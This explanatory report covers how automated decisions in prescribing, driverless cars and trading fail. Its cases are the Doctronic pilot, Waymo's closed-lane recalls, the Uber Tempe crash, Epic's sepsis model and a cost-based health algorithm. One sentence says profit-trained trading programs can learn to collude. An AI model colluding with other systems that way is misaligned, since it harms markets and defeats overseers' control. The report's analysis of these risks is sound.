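# Automated decisions in healthcare, transport and finance: how they cause harm unprompted or under manipulation, and how engineers limit the harm

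## How automated decisions are made in hospitals, vehicles and markets

An automated decision system is software that turns data into an action, or into a recommendation that people normally follow, without a person deciding each case. Some of these systems consist of a few pages of fixed rules. Others contain a model trained on past examples, and some of the newest use a language model's output to run other programs. Health companies use such systems to renew prescriptions, car companies to drive, and brokers to buy and sell shares. Most of the decisions are routine and turn out well. Harmful decisions generally happen because something goes wrong by itself or because somebody manipulates the system.

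### From data to result

Engineers often describe an automated decision as a loop of five steps. The system collects data, estimates the situation, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, which becomes data for the next round. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same cycle for language models that operate tools: observe, reason, act, update the memory, and repeat until a stopping condition is met. The paper also points out that errors can accumulate over the rounds and that some actions are irreversible. A wrong estimate in one round leads to an action that changes the situation the next round starts from.

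In Utah, a company called Doctronic uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions under a state pilot. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the steps. A woman running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for example, proves her identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the name, drug and dose. The system checks for more recent records in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between American doctors and pharmacies. It then asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

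All of that is data collection. The system then estimates whether the drug still suits her at this dose, and can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days, pass the case to a physician or turn the request down. A renewal goes to the pharmacy she chooses, with a notice to the pharmacist that it came from an AI system. The last step, observing the result, is the weakest because evidence that a renewal was a mistake arrives later, as a complaint, a report of a bad reaction or a physician's review of the file, if it arrives at all.

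The first step has gaps too. Unlike a pharmacist, the system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026). In May 2026, Utah officials examined whether renewals should depend on access to the electronic record at the patient's regular clinic (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

A lane change goes through the same steps in seconds. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a slow truck on a highway. Software uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to list nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a predicted path. A car in the next lane is 30 metres behind and closing at 5 metres per second. If the manoeuvre takes four seconds and both cars hold their speed, the gap at the end will be 30 − 4 × 5 = 10 metres, which is too short at highway speed, so the driverless car waits. If the software had estimated the closing speed at 2 metres per second,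 the predicted gap would have been 22 metres and the car might have changed lanes. A modest error in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision, even though the rule for choosing is the same. Once the car starts to move over, it receives new sensor readings many times a second and can still abandon the lane change.

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares without pushing the price down. Its broker's software splits the order into pieces. It reads quotes and trades from the exchange's data feed, estimates how many shares will trade in the next few minutes, and sets the size and price of the next piece. If the rule is to stay at 10 per cent of trading and the estimate is 50,000 shares, the next piece is 5,000. The software checks that piece against preset limits and sends it to the exchange. If a buyer is waiting, the exchange reports what was sold within a fraction of a second.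 The fund's own selling partly determines the prices the software reads next.

The three loops differ most in how soon a mistake shows up in the data. The car and the trading program receive data on the results of their actions almost at once, so software can correct mistakes quickly, but a person has hardly any time to step in. A doctor would have days to reconsider a prescription renewal, but may have little new information to prompt a review.

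### How far people are involved

A system's level of autonomy describes what people still do when it makes decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. With the human out of the loop, the system runs within preset constraints and people don't routinely take part. Their example is balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. With a human in command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system calls in a person, and the system works within them.

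They treat the difference between "in" and "on" as the crucial one. The first arrangement requires a person's approval as part of the decision, while the second only gives a person the chance to overrule it. They also expect a single system to combine arrangements or switch between them. Doctronic's system is designed this way. It passes complicated cases to a physician and is eventually meant to send simple ones straight to the pharmacy.

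SAE International, an association of engineers, defines a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the person must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within stated conditions.

In late 2026 the three sectors are automated to different degrees. Trading was automated first. Software generates most orders on the large stock exchanges, and people set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Prescribing has been automated more slowly. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal in July, and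 that the company expected to end these reviews soon. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah had since approved three more pilots that could end with care plans and medications reaching patients without human review.

### Hazard, safety and the conditions of use

Safety engineers distinguish a harm from the hazard that precedes it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. A car that starts to change lanes based on a wrong estimate of the traffic behind it is in a hazardous state even if there is no other car to hit. A prescription waiting at the pharmacy at last year's dose is also a hazard, and a pharmacist who spots it removes the hazard before the patient is harmed. Hazards are usually far more common than injuries, so engineers can find and count them without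 waiting for someone to get hurt.

Al-Refai and colleagues use the common definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safe system can therefore still fail, as long as its failures are rare or mild enough. A system can also be unsafe when every part works, because its designers left a gap in the specification or because its abilities fall short of the task. Security is protection against people who interfere on purpose. An intruder who only copies patient files breaches security without creating a medical hazard, but one who alters a dose in those files also creates a hazard.

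Whether a risk is acceptable depends on where and for whom the system runs. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers say it is intended for. The term comes from driving, where the conditions include types of road, speeds and weather, but it can be applied to other systems. A trading program's domain might be certain shares, certain hours and a certain range of prices. Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic's domain is limited to Utah residents, existing prescriptions with no change of treatment, and a list of 192 entries that runs from vitamins to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The agreement excludes controlled substances.

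Al-Refai and colleagues draw from the international standard ISO 21448 the duties to define the system's domain, detect when the system has left it, and trigger a safe fallback when it has. Detection is often the hard part. A car can detect that it is on the wrong road by checking its position against a map, but a renewal program has no comparable way to detect that a patient has forgotten to mention a new medicine.

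### Harm with and without an attacker

When there is no attacker, the fault lies in the data, the model, the goal or the surroundings. A record may be out of date. A model trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's, a mismatch called distribution shift. The goal may be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, as when cost of care stands in for severity of illness. Other automated systems in the surroundings may react to the same signal at the same moment.

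Induced harm requires someone who controls part of the input. They may alter an input to make the model give a wrong output (an adversarial input), tamper with the data a model learns from or consults (data poisoning), or send false signals, such as orders that a trader intends to cancel (spoofing). None of this need involve breaking into a computer, because these systems are designed to take in road signs, patients' photographs and other traders' orders from outside.

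Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose from a label photograph that the patient supplies. The photograph may not match the real prescription, whether through an honest mistake or deception. A patient may photograph last year's bottle although her doctor has since lowered the dose, or submit a label that is not genuine. The query to Surescripts offers some protection in both cases, since a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule sends the case to a physician, but only as far as the Surescripts records are complete.

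The weakness can cause errors more often when someone exploits it deliberately than when it is triggered by chance. Suppose the label reader gets a dose wrong once in 10,000 renewals. Over 100,000 renewals, chance would produce about ten errors, scattered across the drugs people take. Someone who knows what causes the error can produce it repeatedly, for a drug of their choosing. Trials on ordinary patients therefore measure the accidental risk fairly well but provide very little information about the deliberate one.

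Utah's officials reported separately on harm in ordinary use and under manipulation. In their *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update, about three months after the launch, they wrote that they had heard of no serious safety incidents and judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. An outside red team, testers who act as attackers, had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use.

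Sharma and Pursiainen instead sort weaknesses by where they begin. Some begin inside the system, such as a worn sensor or a software defect, some begin outside it, and others are a mixture, where outside pressure exploits an inner flaw. Their outside group includes both a changeable environment and hostile interference. That is reasonable for robots, but it hides a difference that matters for defence, because an attacker, unlike fog, can study a car and target its cameras where they are weakest.

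The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, does separate the attacker from the accident. Its guidelines of April 2024 for owners of critical infrastructure contain three categories of risk, which SecurityWeek summarised:

- Attacks using AI, in which people use AI to plan, enhance or scale up physical attacks or cyber intrusions.
- Attacks targeting AI systems that support infrastructure.
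- Failures in AI design and implementation, where shortcomings in planning, structure or execution cause malfunctions or other unintended consequences.

This report covers attacks on AI systems and failures of design and implementation. It leaves out the use of AI as an attacker's tool, which raises different questions, mostly about defending computer networks in general.

The boundaries between CISA's categories are not sharp. Its failures of design and implementation include brittleness, statistical bias, over-reliance on AI and weaknesses in the supply chain, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The US Department of Energy instead made supply chain compromise a separate category, alongside unintentional failures, adversarial attacks and hostile applications, as Dark Reading reported in *Feds*. Both choices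 are defensible, since a tampered component is evidence of both an attack and careless purchasing.

### What makes a sector critical

Governments define critical sectors by what would happen if those sectors stopped working. The United States defines national critical functions as those whose disruption or corruption would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety (MITRE, *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, 2023). The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities lists eleven sectors, including health, transport, banking and finance.

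Some automated decisions, such as when to send hospital appointment reminders, need less care than others. How much care a decision needs depends partly on whether a mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm. Nobody can undo a collision, and the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, but an exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade. It also depends on how much time people have to catch the mistake. A patient or pharmacist may have days to catch a bad prescription renewal, but a bad lane change leaves only a second or two to react, and a faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices.

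It also matters how much other services depend on a system. Electricity and telecommunications are the usual examples, because almost everything else stops when they fail. Share prices also affect pension values, loans and other firms' trading programs. One mistaken prescription renewal affects one patient, but software that makes the same mistake for every patient in the same position is a public health problem.

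In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that these sectors are adopting AI faster than its risks can be guarded against. AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications, they write, and it depends in turn on power, water and telecommunications, so a failure in AI can spread to infrastructure and vice versa. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to intervene in real time or reverse course. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and the authors see the same pattern repeating with higher stakes. They therefore insist on acting now, before changes become too costly or impractical.

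They understate the risk in finance when they contrast a bank, where a failed model might mean an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where the power might go out. A faulty financial system can also block payments or run up large losses in minutes. Their argument about cost is stronger, because an operator that has let its experienced staff go cannot quickly return to manual control.

The evidence on whether adoption is ahead of the safeguards is mixed. Early in 2024 the agencies responsible for America's sixteen critical sectors reported that AI mainly supported functions that were already partly automated, and that they expected more complex uses later, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Less than two years later Utah had signed its agreement with Doctronic. Perrone found that the head of the state's medical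 licensing board learned of the programme from news reports of its launch, which supports the Carnegie argument that adoption is ahead. But doctors were still checking every renewal six months after the launch, so the most important safeguard was still in place. Trading firms and robotaxi operators gave up case-by-case approval years ago, and the dispute in those sectors is about how well the remaining safeguards work.

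## Conditions the system was not built for

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now receives. It can happen when a hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images, or when a new virus brings in patients whose blood tests are unlike any in the old records. Sometimes the input looks familiar but requires a different action, as when a traffic light is green but a police officer in the junction is holding up a hand.

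Rare cases cause similar problems even when conditions have not changed. If a situation makes up one case in 100,000, the developers will have few examples of it, and training will have done little to improve the model's answers in that situation.

### How an average hides rare failures

Training adjusts a model until its average error is small. The average error is the sum of p × e over all kinds of case, where p is the share of cases that are of one kind and e is the model's error rate on that kind.

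Suppose 1 drive in 1,000 passes a closed lane, and a model makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of ordinary drives and on half of the drives with a closed lane. Its average error is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.15 per cent. A developer who looks only at the average sees that the model is right on 99.85 per cent of drives, but not that it fails on half of those with a closed lane.

Then the state begins a summer of roadworks, and closed lanes appear on 1 drive in 10. The average error becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1 per cent, which is 34 times as high as before, although the model is unchanged. Testing on data held back from training would not have revealed the problem, because those cases come from the same collection and contain just as few closed lanes. Developers can find the weakness by breaking down the results by condition, but only for conditions that somebody thought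 to label.

### Why confidence can stay high

Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 that people read as confidence. This number often stays high when the input is unfamiliar, so software can't rely on it to decide when to slow a car or call a doctor. A simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A score of 2 gives 88 per cent and a score of 4 gives 98 per cent. A patient with a measurement so extreme that the score is 8 gets 99.97 per cent, higher than any patient in the training data, even though the developers had no data on similar cases. This happens because the output depends on how far a case is from the boundary between the two answers, not on how far it is from known cases.

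Neural networks have the same weakness. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The usual formula for several possible answers also forces their probabilities to add up to 1, so software that can choose only between car, bicycle and pedestrian must divide all of its confidence among those three when it is shown a horse-drawn cart.

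Developers can correct some overconfidence by calibration, which means adjusting a model's confidence scores until about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. But calibration is measured as an average over all answers. If a model gives 10,000 answers with 95 per cent confidence and 9,500 are right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even if it gave 100 of the 10,000 on snowy nights and got only 40 of those right.

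*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested how well several methods of estimating uncertainty stay calibrated as the data shift, for instance as images are blurred more and more. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, and methods that did well on the original data did not always do well on the shifted data. Averaging several separately trained models worked best under shift, though its calibration got worse too. Methods for declining uncertain cases depend on the estimate of uncertainty, so they need testing on shifted data.

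### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks in 2026. In the Phoenix area they passed signs about ramp closures and entered construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The cars could drive through such zones at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal regulator of car safety.)

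Waymo recalled the cars in June. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update, and Waymo began installing this one on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's summary. The update was meant to make the cars detect closed construction zones and stay out of them.

Waymo recorded another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates one entry, by three cars on Route 101, to 5 November. The next day, another robotaxi briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car zigzags slowly across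 all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while people clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and found it confusing at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

On 6 November Waymo updated its software again, this time so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

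California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets as well. The company had now stopped freeway trips in California twice in 2026 over safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

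On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls cover 4,488 cars in all, apparently the whole fleet, with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. Press reports have given both that number and 3,871. The smaller number is from NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and is the regulator's figure for the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

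The recall for hand-directed intersections followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the fault was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still holds. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In an earlier recall over school buses, the cars also set off too soon after stopping correctly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

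Waymo replied that its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. It also pointed out that the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The benchmark claim may well be true, but it does not answer the DMV's objection, because it is another average over all driving. A robotaxi can be safer than a human driver over a million miles but more dangerous on the few miles that run through roadworks, where workers are at risk. To answer the objection, Waymo would have to compare its cars with human drivers at closed lanes.

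The lack of injuries is weak evidence as well. There were about two dozen incidents in spring and autumn. Even if one entry in twenty injured somebody, there would be a 29 per cent chance (0.95^24) of no injuries in 24 entries. The DMV acted before the hazard caused harm, which is reasonable when two updates have failed to remove it. But if Waymo's cars are on average as safe as the company says, the ban also adds some risk, since some passengers will take the same freeway with a human driver instead.

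### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (just under 20 metres per second).

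| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
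| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

Software predicts where an object is going by comparing its successive positions. Uber's system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it then had no record of her movement. If the new classification held for a moment, the software predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane. It assigned no direction of travel to an object classified as "other". Neither rule suited a person walking across the road, and the investigators found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

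Uber's engineers added the one-second delay before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the person behind the wheel could take over. That person was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

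The car had enough time to stop. At a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. At constant speed, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. Even if the brakes needed another second to build up force, the car could have stopped before reaching her if the software had predicted her path at any time in the first three seconds after the radar detected her. More training examples of people walking bicycles might have steadied the classification, but the software would still have discarded her earlier positions and the delay would have remained. Uber changed both after the crash.

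### False alarms and the Epic sepsis model

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. As a danger becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, even if the detector stays the same.

Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm for 80 per cent of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). On an intensive care ward, 10 per cent of patients have the condition. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition and 80 of them set off an alarm. Of the other 900, 10 per cent, or 90, set off a false alarm. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47 per cent, are correct.

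The hospital then installs the same model on its general wards, where 1 per cent of patients have the condition. Out of 1,000 patients, 10 are ill and 8 set off an alarm. The other 990 produce 99 false alarms. Now only 8 alarms in 107 are right, or about 7.5 per cent. In general, with prevalence p, the share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

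The vendor could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity for both wards, but a nurse who used to find one sick patient for every two alarms would now find one for every thirteen. In practice, the sensitivity may change too, because patients on a general ward are often at an earlier stage of the illness and harder to tell from patients without it.

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, suits such alarms because early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sold a model for predicting sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of them.

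The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the alarm threshold the researchers used, sensitivity was 33 per cent and specificity 83 per cent. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases although it raised alarms for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations, and only 12 per cent of the alarms were right. The formula gives 0.33 × 0.07 / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93), or roughly 0.13, which differs slightly because of rounding.

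Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, so part of the gap may come from what each counted as a correct prediction. Epic's objection that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it is weaker, because tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms but can't raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43 per cent in the early weeks, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020.

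These results describe an old version of the model. Ross (2022) reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun to recommend that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. Antibiotic orders had been a problematic input because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the earlier model's performance fell to about the level of chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

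Training a model on local patients addresses the mismatch between hospitals. It doesn't protect a hospital against changes in its own patients, nor does it change the low base rate. If 7 per cent of patients have the condition, more than six in ten alarms would be false even with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

### Whether more data solves the problem

Many engineers would say failures like these are temporary. A fleet of robotaxis records every mistake, the developers add it to the training data, and every car gets the improved software at once, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. Hogan expects robotaxis to improve this way with each recall.

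The argument is strong for conditions that are under-represented but recognisable. A hospital with few older patients in its training data can collect more of their records, and a carmaker can film closed lanes in every state or simulate them. In the first example above, reducing the error at closed lanes from 50 to 5 per cent would cut the error during the summer of roadworks from 5.1 to about 0.6 per cent, though it would barely change the average on ordinary days.

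More data helps less when the fault lies in how the system responds to what it detects. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). More pictures of floods would not fix that unless the developers also changed how the car responds. One of the two causes in the June recall was also of this type, since a car that enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard may have recognised the cones. Developers also can't collect data on a disease or a style of road marking that doesn't exist yet.

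Combinations of unusual conditions are the hardest to prepare for. Suppose there are 30 such conditions, such as fog, a broken traffic light, an officer directing traffic or a spilled load, and each occurs independently on 1 drive in 20. A developer could easily gather thousands of examples of each. But any particular set of five would occur together on only 1 drive in 3.2 million (20^5), and there are 142,506 such sets. In a million drives, about 15,600 would meet at least five of the conditions at once, but 73 per cent of the possible sets of five would never occur. So a fleet would meet difficult combinations every day and still have no recorded example of most of the possible ones.

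Real conditions are not independent. Rain makes both floods and accidents more likely, so some combinations are more common than this estimate suggests and others are rarer. A model also doesn't need an example of every combination if the conditions affect driving separately. Fog calls for a lower speed and a closed lane calls for a lane change, and a car that can do each will probably manage both. Combinations are harder when one condition changes what another requires. If a parked van hides an officer directing traffic at a junction, the car has to act on a signal it can no longer detect. A car trained on many examples of officers and of parked vans could still get this wrong.

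Waymo's record on closed lanes is a fair test of the optimistic view because the condition was already well known by the autumn. The company had 13 documented entries in the spring and updated the software in June, yet at least 11 more incidents followed in October and November. The update may still have lowered the rate, but there is no way to tell without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The later incidents show that engineers can know about a condition for months, collect examples of it and release a fix without making the cars reliable in it.

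## Optimising or measuring the wrong thing

Waymo's engineers knew what a car should do at a closed lane but had trouble making it do so. In other systems, the model performs its task accurately, but developers gave it the wrong task. They can train a model only on something they can measure, so they often settle for a proxy, such as using the length of past hospital stays to represent the days of care a patient needs. Trading programs trained only to make a profit can even learn to collude. Decisions go wrong where the proxy differs from the real goal, and testing the model against the proxy will not reveal these errors.

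### Why high scores contain large errors

Suppose a hospital has room in a care programme for only the few patients who need it most, and ranks everyone by a score S = T + E. Here T is the patient's true need and E is the error in measuring it, which averages zero and is independent of T. The hospital admits everyone whose score is at least c.

The hospital admits a patient with error e if T ≥ c − e, which is more likely the larger e is. Patients with large positive errors are therefore over-represented among those admitted, even though the score is right on average for the whole population.

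If need and error both follow a bell curve, the error's expected share of a patient's distance above the average is

Var(E) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If need has a standard deviation of 10 points and error has one of 5, error accounts on average for 25 / 125, or 20 per cent, of the amount by which a patient's score exceeds the mean. A patient who scores 20 points above the mean therefore has an expected 16 points of extra need and 4 points of error. At 40 points above, the expected error is 8 points, so the error among selected patients grows as the programme becomes more selective. Errors with heavier tails, such as a billing mistake that adds a zero, can make up almost all of the very highest scores.

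Random error of this kind wastes places, but it affects everyone equally. Error that differs between groups is worse. If one group's scores are 5 points lower than other people's at the same level of need, its members have to be 5 points sicker to get in.

### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found an error of that second kind in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. The software did not use race, and patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital.

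At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The software predicted what each patient would cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. An auditor comparing predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

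The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the line with the sickest Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the line. Black patients' share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital could not expect so large a rise from new software, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers also trained models with different targets, using the same patients and the same kind of data for each. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the top group when the target was cost and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

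The paper did not name the developer, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that the model predicted cost well, as designed, and that doctors should consider other things too. It also worked with the researchers, who found the same bias in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. Changing the model to predict a combination of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, but this was an experiment and doesn't show what hospitals later used. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding comes from one algorithm at one centre. Finding the same bias in national data largely resolves the concern about relying on one centre, but other algorithms need their own audits.

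Some audits have found similar faults. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening all predicted stroke. These have little to do with strokes but are signs of a patient who sees doctors often, so the model could underestimate the risk for people who rarely do. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US tax service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap came mainly from a focus on wrongly claimed credits, and a system that looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have produced it.

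### Where to set the threshold

Even a model with the right target only gives a probability. Somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be before the system acts, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the patient is well. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

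p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the predicted probability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. It should therefore sound for some patients who are probably fine. This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so an overconfident model will act at the wrong times even if the hospital has weighed the two harms correctly.

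The threshold for acting moves when the operator bears only some of the costs. Suppose a bank loses $500 on each fraudulent payment it lets through, while blocking an honest payment costs the customer $100 in inconvenience and the bank $5 for a phone call. If the bank counts everyone's costs, it should block a payment when the probability of fraud is above 105 / 605, or 17 per cent. If it counts only its own, the threshold falls to 5 / 505, or 1 per cent. Among payments near that lower threshold, the bank blocks about 100 honest ones for every fraudulent one, and this policy still minimises its own costs. An operator that bore only the cost of false alarms would never act.

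Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic fits this pattern. Several states paid benefits onto prepaid cards issued by the bank, and criminals stole from many of the cards. American law requires the bank to investigate when a cardholder reports a theft, and to refund the money if the report is true. In the autumn of 2020 the bank replaced proper investigations with an automated filter, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 order against it. If the filter flagged a report as suspicious, the bank rejected it and froze the account. The bank lost money when it accepted a false report, but rejecting a true one left an unemployed person without their benefits.

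Two federal regulators fined the bank $225 million in July 2022 and ordered it to compensate customers. The bank settled without admitting the findings, and said that the expanded benefit programme had attracted unprecedented crime. That was true, and the higher rate of fraud justified more suspicion than usual because it raised the probability p for each report. But it didn't change how much a frozen account harms an honest customer, so it gave no reason to lower the threshold.

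### Refusals that produce no data

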